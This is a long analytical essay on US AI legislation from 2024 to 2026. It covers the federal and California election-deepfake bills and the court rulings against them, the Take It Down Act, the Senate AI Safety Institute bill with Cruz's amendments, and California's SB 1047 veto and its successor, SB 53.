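Amy Klobuchar, the Minnesota Democrat who chaired the Senate Rules Committee, proposed two bills that treated deception differently from parody. The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act would have banned using certain AI deepfakes of federal candidates to influence an election or raise money. It exempted satire and news reporting, and it let the candidate sue. The AI Transparency in Elections Act would have required a disclaimer on political ads, including satirical ones, that AI had substantially generated or altered, but not if AI had only cropped a picture or adjusted its colours.

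Both bills had Republican sponsors. *Senate committee passes three bills to safeguard elections from AI*, from Senator Amy Klobuchar's office, lists Josh Hawley and Susan Collins as sponsors of the ban and Lisa Murkowski as a sponsor of the disclaimer bill. But most Republicans on the committee opposed both bills in May 2024, according to The Hill's *Election-related AI bills test bipartisan support for regulation*.

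On July 31, Klobuchar asked the Senate to pass the bills by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Schumer argued in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that without guardrails AI could "totally discredit our entire election system". Klobuchar chose examples of deepfakes that targeted both parties: a fake Elizabeth Warren saying that Republicans should not be allowed to vote, and fake images of Trump hugging Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known adviser on COVID-19.

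Deb Fischer of Nebraska, the committee's senior Republican, objected to each bill. In the Congressional Record (2024), she said she too was concerned about deepfakes. But she argued that the ban was too broad, would cover ads made with common editing software, and used vague terms that would "inevitably chill" protected speech. She also complained that Klobuchar had reused parts of older Democratic election bills.

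Fischer's point about editing software is weak against the disclaimer bill, which excluded minor edits. It is stronger against the ban, because a judge would have to decide during a campaign whether a video was deceptive or only unkind. The history of the older bills explains why Republicans thought Klobuchar's bills were partisan, but it does not show that her bills were wrong.

Republicans in state government had fewer doubts about regulating deepfakes. Klobuchar counted 18 states with laws on AI in elections. Texas had banned deepfake videos of candidates and Utah had required disclaimers, both by unanimous votes. Governor Ron DeSantis had signed a disclaimer law in Florida, and Klobuchar asked whether her colleagues wanted to claim that it was unconstitutional.

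### Two agencies and one gap

In July 2024, the FCC's three Democrats outvoted its two Republicans to propose a disclosure rule for political ads (Nextgov, *FCC proposes requiring advertisers to disclose AI in political ads*, 2024). Broadcasters would have to ask advertisers whether a political ad contained AI-generated content and, if it did, disclose this on air and in their political advertising files. The proposal would not ban or restrict any ad (Federal Register, 2024).

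Carr (2024) argued in *Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr, Dissenting* that Congress had given only the Federal Election Commission (FEC) authority over campaign disclosures. He also thought the timing was reckless, since public comment on the FCC's proposed rule would still be open in September, when some states would begin early voting. The FEC's Republican chairman, Sean Cooksey, agreed and told the FCC to drop the plan. Its Democratic vice chair, Ellen Weintraub, replied that no one agency had "the jurisdiction or capacity" to deal with the whole problem, according to Newsday.

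Carr's practical objections were better than his account of the Democrats' motives. The FCC wanted to cover any image, audio or video generated with "computational technology" that depicted a person or event. Almost every modern advertisement fits that description. Carr predicted that lawyers would tell campaigns to label everything, and viewers learn nothing from a label that appears on every ad. The FCC also had no power over streaming services and social media, so the same ad could carry a warning on television and none online, where viewers might then take it for real.

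Carr suggested that Democrats wanted new rules because they were nervous about falling behind Republicans in using AI. He was quoting Subramanian's article, which reports that fear. But it also reports that Biden's campaign was already using AI to draft emails and find voters, and had forbidden its staff to make deepfakes. Some Democrats were afraid of looking like hypocrites if they used the technology more boldly.

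The FEC had been considering a narrower request since July 2023. Public Citizen, a consumer group, wanted it to state in a rule that the existing ban on "fraudulent misrepresentation" covers deliberately deceptive AI content. On September 19, 2024, the commissioners voted 3 to 1, with two abstentions, not to write new rules. They then voted 5 to 1 for guidance that the ban applies regardless of the technology used, according to *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI* from AAPC, a political consultants' trade group.

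The ban is narrow, however. According to the FEC's *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024), it bars candidates and their agents from posing as another candidate or party in a damaging way, and bars anyone from posing as a candidate or party to raise money. A consultant who acted alone and asked for no money, as Kramer said he had, would fall outside both parts. The *Statement of Commissioners Dara Lindenbaum and Shana M. Broussard on Interpretive Rule* (2024) welcomed a bipartisan step but called it a small piece of the puzzle. Public Citizen's *FEC's Spineless 'Compromise' Proposal Leaves U.S. Elections Vulnerable* accused the commissioners of preparing to "punt".

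Each Republican objection was reasonable by itself, but together they left nobody to act. Carr wanted the FCC to leave the matter to the FEC. Eight weeks later, the FEC decided to rely on its existing statute. Only Congress could widen that statute, and Fischer had just stopped it from doing so. Trump made Carr chairman of the FCC in January 2025. None of the federal proposals had produced national rules by March 2026, according to Broadcast Law Blog's *AI in Political Attack Ads*.

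### California's laws in court

Democrats in California did not need Republican votes. Governor Gavin Newsom signed three bills on September 17, 2024:

- AB 2839 banned people from distributing "materially deceptive" digital content likely to harm a candidate or undermine confidence in an election result. Satirists could publish such content only with a disclaimer, and anyone who received it could sue.
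- AB 2655 told large online platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates within 72 hours of a report, the deadline given by Pew Research Center (2025).
- AB 2355 required political committees to label ads that AI had generated or substantially altered, according to WashU Law's *Political Media*.

Christopher Kohls, a conservative YouTuber, sued over the first two within minutes. In July he had posted a mock campaign video in which a clone of Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". He had labelled it as parody, but Musk shared it without a disclaimer and Newsom denounced it. Klobuchar said in the Senate that her ban would not cover the video, though she wanted it to carry a disclaimer. Newsom cited the video when he signed AB 2839. But legislators had introduced the bill in February, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign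 ads* (2024), so they cannot have written it in response to Kohls.

Judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839 on October 2, 2024, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel". Newsom's spokesman said satire was alive and well in California "even for those who miss the punchline", according to Fortune (2024).

Mendez struck the law down the following August. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025), he accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes. But when a state restricts speech because of its subject or viewpoint, the First Amendment also requires it to use the least restrictive means that would work, a demanding test called strict scrutiny.

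The law failed this test partly because it punished only damaging fakes. It could apply to a fake video of a candidate taking a bribe, but not to one of her rescuing a drowning child. The pictures of Trump with Black supporters would probably have been legal too, because they flattered him. California compared its law to the rules on defamation and fraud. Mendez answered that the law covered content that was only "reasonably likely" to cause harm, whereas fraud requires someone to have relied on the lie or suffered an injury.

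Mendez thought the state could have relied on fact-checking and people answering false speech with more speech. He also rejected the satire disclaimer. Kohls's lawyers say in the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024) that the label would "kill the joke" and was too big to fit on Kohls's videos.

The case for labelling satire is stronger than this suggests, because a joke can lose its context when strangers repost it, as happened with the Trump pictures. Answering speech with speech also works badly against a robocall two days before a vote, since the other side may not know who received it. But a much narrower law against lying to people about when or whether they can vote would cover that call without affecting Kohls.

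Mendez struck down AB 2655 on different grounds, holding that it conflicted with Section 230, a federal statute that protects platforms from liability for what their users post (The Washington Times, 2025). Musk's company X had joined the challenge, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). California appealed in September 2025. The following March, two free-speech groups supported the satirists in FIRE's *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026).

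Other states then lost similar cases. The Babylon Bee, a conservative satire site that had also sued California, challenged Hawaii's law, and a federal judge struck it down in January 2026 (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down*, 2026). In Montana, Republicans tried to use such a law. Two state lawmakers in Republican primaries complained about mailers that showed them waving a pride flag, and the committee that sent the mailers sued (Drew, *Digitally altered political mailers spur lawsuit over Montana AI law*). The committee won in September 2026 (Hansen, *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*).

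George W. Bush appointed Mendez, Biden appointed the judge in Hawaii, and Barack Obama appointed the one in Montana. That mix of appointments makes it hard to dismiss the free-speech objection as a Republican pretext. It also makes for an awkward answer to Klobuchar's question about DeSantis, though the rulings do not decide whether Florida's law is constitutional.

By June 2026, more than 30 states had some law on AI in political ads, most commonly one requiring a label, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). An attack ad from March 2026 shows that a label may achieve little. In the ad, a convincing AI copy of James Talarico, a Democratic Senate candidate, read out what appeared to be his old tweets, along with remarks the ad's makers had added, such as "so true". Broadcast Law Blog noted that the words "AI Generated" appeared in small type in one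 corner. Viewers who read the label would know that the picture was fake, but not which of the words were Talarico's.

### Why the Take It Down Act passed

In a June 2024 letter that Carr quoted, Ted Cruz and three other Republican senators told the FCC that it had "no authority to police the content of political advertising". Later that month, Cruz and Klobuchar introduced the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to knowingly publish sexual images of an identifiable person without consent, whether the images are real or AI-made. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim.

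This time no senator objected, and the Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent in February 2025. The House passed it 409 to 2, and Trump signed it on May 19.

The victim of a fake nude is much easier to identify than the victim of a deceptive campaign video. Elliston Berry, a Texas teenager whose classmate had used AI to make fake nudes of her, campaigned for the law. She could say that the pictures showed her and that she had not agreed to them. California had let anyone who received a deceptive campaign video sue over it, because the supposed victims included the whole electorate.

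Cruz and Klobuchar's bill also covered only intimate images, and its criminal offence excludes images that are a matter of public concern. A moderator who receives a removal request has to decide what the picture shows and whether the person consented, but not what a candidate believes or whether a reasonable voter would recognise a parody. Intimate images can also do harm without fooling anyone, since a girl may still find a fake nude picture humiliating when her classmates know it is fake. The Harris video does no such harm to a voter who learns that it is a parody.

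It probably helped that the legislators were not writing rules for their own campaigns. Neither party expected to lose votes because a platform had removed a fake nude, whereas any limit on political ads could hurt one side more than the other. Congress had also written Section 230, so it could give platforms a new duty that a state such as California could not.

Despite the agreement, digital rights groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, warned that platforms would delete lawful posts to meet the 48-hour deadline, which is shorter than California's. They also feared that people would send false requests to remove criticism. Trump made that fear easier to understand when he told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the bill himself, because "nobody gets treated worse than I do online". The law gives him no right to have ordinary criticism removed, but platforms may not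 always check requests carefully in the time allowed.

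## How the framings met in one Senate bill, July 2024

The Senate Commerce Committee approved the Take It Down Act on July 31, 2024, at the meeting where Cruz gave his speech about regulatory capture. The committee also considered the Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 4178), a bill sponsored by senators from both parties to put the AI Safety Institute into law. Cruz used his amendments to raise race, the environment, foreign agreements and the Biden order, so the committee had to decide which parts of Biden's AI policy it could keep without the others.

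### A voluntary institute

Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the committee, introduced the bill in April with Todd Young, an Indiana Republican. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper, Blackburn Introduce Bill* names the other original sponsors as John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. Biden's administration had created the institute without a vote in Congress, so a new administration could close it the same way. MeriTalk reported that the institute's future beyond 2024 was in some doubt unless Congress acted.

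The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (U.S. Congress, 2024), as the committee sent it to the full Senate, gave NIST 90 days to establish the institute. The institute would help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI systems, using public information and whatever companies chose to share. Its director would get no new enforcement power, so a developer could refuse to show the institute a model and release it anyway. The bill therefore required less of developers than the Biden order did or Romney's group proposed.

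The sponsors were more specific about dangerous capabilities. NIST and the Energy Department would run a testing programme with the national laboratories, giving priority to certain security problems, including autonomous cyberattacks by AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They would also have to consider how their tests applied to models trained mainly on biological data, because such models might help someone create a pandemic. Companies could volunteer their models for testing. Other parts of the bill would offer prizes for AI research, open up government datasets and order a study of regulations that held AI back.

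The sponsors said less about discrimination. Biden had defined red-teaming to include the search for "harmful or discriminatory outputs". In their April text, the sponsors kept "harmful outputs" and left out "discriminatory", so they had begun to separate safety testing from equity before Cruz offered any amendments. The committee's final version defined red-teaming only as "structured adversarial testing efforts". It also dropped the April text's request that the institute write voluntary guidelines to stop AI systems from violating "privacy rights or other rights". The final version did keep one provision related to discrimination, which required officials choosing which datasets to publish to consider whether the data represented the whole population.

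### Who supported it, and why

Each sponsor could describe the bill differently. In her office's *Commerce Committee Passes Blackburn, Cantwell, Young Bipartisan Bill* (2024), Sen. Marsha Blackburn talked about Tennessee's Oak Ridge National Laboratory, detecting fentanyl and securing the border. She said the bill would make sure "the government helps, rather than hinders" new technology. Young promised a fertile environment for innovation "while accounting for potential risks". According to Communications Daily's *Senate Republicans Suggest Trump Should Rescind Biden's AI EO*, Schumer said the day's AI bills would help the country compete with the Chinese Communist Party and put guardrails on AI.

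Two days before the meeting, more than 45 companies and organisations signed a letter asking Congress to make the institute permanent. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute*, Cantwell's staff presented the letter as support for the bill. Transformer listed OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft among the endorsers. In October a technology trade association and an AI policy group organised a second letter, ITI and ARI (2024), which named S. 4178 and a similar House bill. Its more than 60 signatories, now including Anthropic and Google, warned that the United States risked "letting other countries write the rules".

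Cruz could cite these names as evidence of regulatory capture, since large companies were again asking for a government body. But voluntary guidelines are a poor way to keep out competitors, because a start-up can ignore them. The October signatories also included Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which promote open models and would have had reason to fear a licensing system. Groups worried about catastrophe, such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, signed as well, but no major civil rights organisation did.

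Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu sponsored the House bill, H.R. 9497. They called their institution the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability, though its mission still included safety. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, compared the two bills in its *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024) and thought both relied too much on voluntary cooperation. The House bill offered $10 million for the first year and up to 15 specialist hires, while the Senate bill allowed 30 hires but set aside no money for its institute. The Future of Life Institute considered even 30 far too few.

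Both parties could support the institute partly because it would have little effect on anyone who did not want its help. Their agreement on the bill is not evidence that they would have agreed on mandatory tests.

### Cruz's amendments

Cruz had filed dozens of amendments by the day before the meeting, Axios reported. In one, he proposed to replace the whole bill with a text that included a ten-year moratorium on AI regulations contained in the Biden order or the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. Congress would also have had to approve every major AI rule from the Commerce Department. The amendments that he offered at the meeting were narrower:

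| Cruz's amendment | Result |
|---|---|
| Revoke the Biden order | Failed 14 to 12, on party lines |
| Stop the president from regulating AI unless Congress explicitly authorised it | Failed |
| Remove the AI Safety Institute from the bill | Failed |
| Ban environmental impact assessments of AI | Failed |
| Require both chambers of Congress to approve international AI agreements | Failed, with Young the only Republican against |
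| Limit a separate AI accountability bill to high-impact uses | Failed |
| Forbid federal policies that promote listed ideas about race, sex and equitable AI | Passed by voice vote |
| Require certification and audits of outside staff who work for agencies on AI | Passed |

Cantwell objected to the vote on revoking the Biden order, saying it was not "in any of the legislation before us today". She was nearly right, since the committee's final text mentions the order only once, in a provision on sharing datasets. Cruz argued that the bill would expand what Biden had started, and it would have given a lasting legal basis to an institute Biden's administration had set up. None of the bill's Republican sponsors voted with the Democrats to keep the order. They could support the institute and still want to repeal the policy it came from.

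DLA Piper's *Major AI legislation advances in Senate* (2024) describes two other amendments to limit the government's role, one on presidential regulation and one on removing the institute. The law firm reports that Republicans' amendments failed "mostly along party lines" but gives no vote count for either of these.

Cruz said that requiring environmental assessments "for every single innovation" would surrender AI leadership to China. Nextgov's *Party line differences emerge over AI oversight, international partnerships* (2024) reported that the bill would require developers to do them. But the bill's provisions on testing and standards contain no such requirement, so the amendment looks more like a precaution against later rules. According to MeriTalk, Cruz had also complained that NIST listed environmental impact and the worsening of "systemic biases" among the risks of generative AI.

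Cruz's amendment on foreign agreements responded to Harris's diplomacy in Britain. He feared that officials would use such agreements as what he called a back door for European-style regulation. Cantwell replied that the agreements were not binding and let the United States promote its own interests abroad. The committee did accept a restriction on China from Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican. It barred China from the bill's international alliances on AI standards until the US Trade Representative found that China was keeping its World Trade Organization commitments. The Future of Life Institute warned that this could prevent technical cooperation on safety with a country that also builds advanced AI.

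The amendment on outside staff came from Cruz's complaint that companies were placing their people in government. It would require fellows, contractors and consultants to certify, along with the head of the agency, that they would not perform functions reserved for government. Inspectors general would check each year what these people did and who paid them. This is milder than Nextgov's description of the amendment as a ban on people linked to big technology companies doing AI policy work. The amendment addressed the worry about capture through disclosure and did not change the institute itself.

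### Thirteen forbidden ideas

The amendment on race, sex and equitable AI would have applied to every federal agency, not just the institute. Within seven days of the bill becoming law, the president would have had to issue a directive prohibiting any agency action, rule or guidance, even optional advice, that included policies to "require, recommend, promote, or encourage" any of 13 ideas.

The first nine ideas concern race and sex in general and closely follow a list in Trump's September 2020 order on diversity training. Agencies could not promote the idea that one race or sex is inherently superior, that the United States is fundamentally racist or sexist, or that people are inherently oppressive because of their race or sex. They could not encourage discrimination, or teach that members of one race or sex should not try to treat others without regard to race or sex. They also could not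 promote the ideas that a person's race or sex determines their moral character, makes them responsible for what others did in the past, or should make them feel guilty. The ninth forbidden idea is that meritocracy or hard work is racist or sexist.

The remaining four concern AI, and the clearest example of their effect is the résumé screener that passed 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women.

- **Equitable design.** No agency could recommend that the vendor design the screener to prevent a disparate impact on women.
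- **Changes to data.** No agency could advise the vendor to alter the résumés or other data that went into the screener for that purpose.
- **Impact assessments.** No agency could encourage the employer to compare the two selection rates before using the screener, if the aim was to ensure equity. The EEOC's 2023 guidance had explained how to make that comparison.
- **Federal review of data.** No agency could promote reviews of developers' data to make a system fit the agency's own view of bias or misinformation and contain nothing contrary to the government's position.

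The last item addresses the Republican fear of censorship, though many Democrats would also object to officials removing opinions contrary to government policy. The other three concern disparate impact, which is unrelated to a chatbot's political answers. Cruz listed political slant and algorithmic discrimination together and applied the same remedy to both.

The amendment would not have repealed Title VII. A woman the screener rejected could still have sued, and an employer could still have compared the rates on its own initiative. But federal officials could not have recommended the comparison. Because Congress would have ordered the ban, a later president could not have revoked it the way Trump revoked the Biden order.

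There is a serious argument for part of this. If a vendor adjusts the screener until 48 women pass instead of 40, and the number of interviews is fixed, some men lose their places. A Republican could say that this treats applicants differently because of sex, which the amendment also forbids agencies to encourage. A civil rights lawyer would reply that the vendor may only be removing a criterion that never measured ability, such as an unbroken employment history. Who is right depends on the adjustment. The argument does not work against impact assessments, though, because calculating two selection rates only shows whether there is a difference to explain and does not change anyone's chances of an interview.

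The amendment also conflicted with the rules for the government's own AI that Harris had announced in March. Those rules required, for example, that a diagnostic tool in a veterans' hospital be checked for racial bias. Officials might have kept that test by calling it an accuracy check, but a cautious agency lawyer could have considered the test a forbidden impact assessment.

### What each side said about it

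Former Biden officials called the amendment an erosion of civil rights law. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University professor, had worked on the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in Biden's White House. In a post quoted by IT Brew (2024), he wrote that besides destroying Cantwell's bill, the amendment "guts the AI EO, the OMB guidance and any future action" on AI by the federal government. OMB, the White House budget office, wrote the rules for agencies' own use of AI.

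He was right about much of the civil rights work, but he overstated the rest. The amendment did not change the Biden order's reporting requirements for powerful models, except perhaps where companies tested for discriminatory outputs. It also kept the bill's tests for cyberattacks and weapons. The Center for AI Policy, which cared most about catastrophic risk, praised the committee the same day in *Four Bills Advance to Ensure Commonsense AI Governance and Innovation* (2024). Someone who wanted protection from dangerous models could still see progress in a bill that a defender of AI equity considered ruined.

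A Republican spokesperson defended the amendment by citing its clause against rules that call one race superior to another. Almost everyone would accept that clause, and it is hard to think of a federal AI policy that broke it. The clause does not justify barring agencies from recommending a test for disparate impact.

News reports were selective too. MeriTalk summarised the amendment with its clauses on racial superiority and on calling the country fundamentally racist or sexist, while Transformer quoted the parts on equitable design and impact assessments. Both summaries were accurate, but it would probably have been hard to tell from MeriTalk's why anyone objected to the amendment, or from Transformer's why Democrats had let it pass.

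The Democratic majority said it wanted to save time. In a statement quoted by IT Brew, a committee spokesperson said Cantwell had accepted the text instead of giving Cruz "a platform to amplify divisive rhetoric". The spokesperson added that Cantwell had other Republicans' support and expected "many opportunities to fix the legislation" later. Time was short, because the committee had already postponed the meeting more than once and had 33 bills and two nominations to get through.

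That cannot be the whole explanation, because Democrats found time to defeat several of Cruz's other amendments and presumably had the votes to defeat this one. They may also have wanted to avoid a recorded vote. Cruz's list mixed popular statements with disputed ones, which made it easier to accept than to vote against. Three months before an election, an opponent could have told voters that a senator had voted against a ban on teaching racial superiority, without mentioning résumé screeners.

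After the vote, neither side said much about the compromise in public. Five sponsors from both parties praised the bill in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation*, but none of them mentioned the amendment. Neither did the companies and groups that signed the October letter. Their silence does not prove that they approved, since a joint letter with more than 60 signatories tends to leave out points of disagreement. But they asked for a final law based on the two bills without demanding that the amendment be removed.

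### How much the votes reveal

The meeting supports the idea that safety testing could keep Republican support if it was separate from equity. Young, Blackburn and Roger Wicker, a Mississippi Republican who had joined as a sponsor that week, backed an institute that would test models for cyberattack and weapons risks. Democrats went ahead with the institute even after the committee had attached a ban on much of their civil rights agenda. Both sides could support testing whether a model could help build a weapon without agreeing on what bias meant.

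The evidence for broad Republican support is weaker. The Senate Commerce Committee (2024) lists S. 4178 as passed by voice vote, in which members call out "aye" or "no", the chair judges which side has won, and no one records how each member voted. Most Republicans may have supported the bill, or they may have disliked it and seen no point in demanding a count they would lose. The failed attempt to remove the institute suggests that at least some of them did not want the institute.

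Republican support is easier to count for another bill from the same meeting, the CREATE AI Act, which would have provided researchers with shared computing resources. It passed 19 to 7, and the Democratic side had 14 votes, so at least five Republicans supported it. But senators who supported that bill might still have opposed government safety tests.

Democrats' view of the amendment is just as unclear. They expected to change the text, so accepting it in committee was a smaller concession than voting for it on the Senate floor. Fewer than 30 of the 100 senators sat on the committee, and the House had its own bill. The case shows that a compromise was possible in committee, but not that both parties in Congress would have agreed to its terms.

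### The repair that never came

Tony Samp, who led AI policy at DLA Piper, told Axios (*Senate Commerce approves AI and telecom bills*, 2024) that November and December had always been the window for a compromise on AI. His firm thought parts of the bills might pass as amendments to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential. By December, Schumer and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, had added their names to S. 4178, bringing its sponsors to four Republicans, four Democrats and one independent.

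Cantwell reported the bill to the Senate on December 18, 2024, and it went onto the calendar for a possible vote, according to The Lobby News' *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024*. All 13 forbidden ideas were still in it. The Senate had not voted on the bill when that Congress ended about two weeks later, and AGORA's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* lists it as defunct.

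Democrats therefore never had to show whether they would accept the amendment to get the institute written into law, and Cruz's ban never took effect. The institute still had no statute establishing it when Trump took office, so his administration could rename it in 2025 without Congress's approval.

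## Where party did not predict position

Senators on the Commerce Committee mostly voted with their parties on Cruz's amendments, but California's Democrats were divided that summer over SB 1047, a state bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophe. A Democrat from San Francisco wrote the bill, and Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic former Speaker of the House, campaigned against it. Elon Musk supported it six weeks after endorsing Trump.

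### What SB 1047 required

State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. The final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a newly trained model only if training it took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing at average cloud prices. The Biden order had set the same threshold for operations but none for cost.

The cost threshold mattered because computing tends to get cheaper. If 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million and prices then halved, a developer would have to use twice as many operations before the bill applied. A state agency could have changed the operations threshold from 2027, but the dollar threshold would have risen only with inflation. A start-up with a $50 million budget could therefore have come under the bill only by retraining a model the bill already covered, using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations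 at a cost of more than $10 million.

Wiener's bill covered "critical harms", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. They also included harm on that scale caused by a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious enough crime. Wiener's list was broader than that of Romney's group, which had left out the risk of losing control of an AI system. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

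Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it from theft, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety plan with only sensitive details removed. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for someone else to repeat the tests. It could not have released a model that posed an "unreasonable risk". It would also have had to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year.

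The developer would not have needed a licence and would have decided for itself whether the risk was unreasonable, but the attorney general could have sued if it broke the rules. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the model's computing cost, or $10 million for a $100 million model, and 30 percent for a repeat violation, in addition to any damages. KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’* reported that amendments had stopped the attorney general from suing over negligence before a catastrophe. This slightly overstated the change, since the final text still covered imminent threats and let a court order a company to stop.

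The bill passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and then the Senate by 30 to 9, according to Plural Policy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the academics who had warned in *Science* about extreme risks, supported it. Hinton called it "legislation with real teeth" in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, published by the Office of Senator Scott Wiener. The bill's sponsors included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode Justice, a youth group.

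### Democrats who used Republican arguments

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, represented part of Silicon Valley. In an August 7 letter to Wiener (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), she said the bill was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored demonstrable harms such as discrimination and misinformation. She also thought the science of testing was too immature to support legal duties, because without agreed tests a developer could not yet confirm with confidence that a model was capable of a critical harm.

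Eight days later, she and seven other California Democrats in the House asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) lists Ro Khanna and Anna Eshoo among them. In her own statement, Pelosi called the bill "more harmful than helpful" to the goal of leading in AI while protecting consumers, according to Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024). Politico had suggested that she opposed Wiener because he might run against her daughter to succeed her in the House, but Pelosi told KQED that the bill "has nothing to do with elections". San Francisco Mayor London Breed, usually Wiener's ally, also wanted more work done on the bill.

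In London, Harris had urged governments to address present harms as well as catastrophe, but Lofgren cited those harms as a reason to reject a bill on catastrophic risk. Lofgren viewed the evidence for that risk much as Cruz did, though she took concern about bias seriously and he had mocked it.

Lofgren and Eshoo also made an argument about regulatory capture that was close to his. Supporters said the bill would affect only a few large companies. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) replied that this was a danger, because those few companies could influence the regulators and protect their power. They also feared that developers would stop releasing open models, which small companies depended on.

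Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, rejected the word "hypothetical". He wrote that he was concerned with new pathogens and attacks on the power grid, the same risks that Biden had addressed in his order. He also explained that California legislators usually deal with one problem per bill. About 30 other AI bills were still pending, including several on deepfakes and AB 2930, which would have required impact assessments for automated decision tools.

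This is a good answer to the complaint that Wiener had ignored discrimination, since a bill on one risk need not cover another. But it depended on the other bills passing. The deepfake bills became law, but AB 2930 did not. California's Democrats ended the session with neither a law on catastrophic AI nor a broad law on algorithmic discrimination.

Lofgren and Wiener disagreed about how the shutdown requirement would affect open models. Lofgren said developers would need a "kill switch", and that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that someone else could turn off. Wiener replied that the requirement applied only to models in the developer's possession. The final text supports him, because it limits a shutdown to models the developer controls.

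His opponents had a better case on liability. If a company released a covered model's weights and a stranger removed its safeguards for a few thousand dollars, the altered copy would still have counted as a version of the company's model under the bill. The company would therefore have had to take reasonable care to prevent the copy from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Only someone who retrained the model above the higher thresholds would have become its legal developer. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told Roll Call that this was like blaming whoever produced the raw materials for something dangerous. A supporter could answer that nobody can recall a model's weights after publishing them, so the company should consider what strangers might do with them before release. The duty to take reasonable care also would not have made the company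 liable for everything a stranger did.

Opponents of the bill came from more than one party and more than one part of the industry. Google opposed it, as did Mozilla, which supports other kinds of AI regulation. In a letter published by NetChoice (2024), a technology trade group, signatories who said they came from "across the ideological spectrum" objected that the bill regulated the development of models instead of their misuse.

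The local economy explains some of this better than party does. Lofgren called technology the engine of California's prosperity and worried that companies would leave. Wiener answered that his bill applied to any developer doing business in California, so a company could not avoid it by moving its headquarters. Local interests cannot explain everything, though, because Wiener represented San Francisco, where many of these companies had their offices.

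### Newsom's veto and the law that followed

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his message to the state senate, Newsom (2024) wrote that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He said it would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

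The first reason supports regulating more models rather than exempting the largest ones, unless one thinks that legislators who have passed one law will feel they have dealt with the problem. The second reason applies better to discrimination than to catastrophic risk. Colorado had regulated systems by the decisions they helped to make, because a résumé screener does harm where an employer uses it. But a general chatbot could explain how to make a pathogen to someone at home, which no regulator would classify as a high-risk setting.

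Unlike Cruz, Newsom did not dismiss the danger. "We cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur," he wrote, adding that California might well need its own rules if Congress did not act. But he wanted those rules to be based on evidence about what AI systems could do. He also noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California.

The response to the veto also crossed party lines. Roll Call reported that Marc Andreessen, who was backing Trump, thanked Newsom, a Democrat, on X for choosing "freedom to compute" over "doomerism". Lofgren also praised Newsom in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), and said that AI rules should come from the federal government. Wiener said the veto left powerful companies with "no binding restrictions", given Congress's "continuing paralysis". He was right about Congress,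 which let the AI Safety Institute bill die three months later.

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts on powerful models, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed Wiener's narrower successor, SB 53 (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). It requires large developers to report serious incidents and publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, but the bill set no particular standard for their plans, according to a draft analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The law took effect in January 2026 without the annual audits or the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models that Newsom had rejected.

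### Hawley's populist case for regulation

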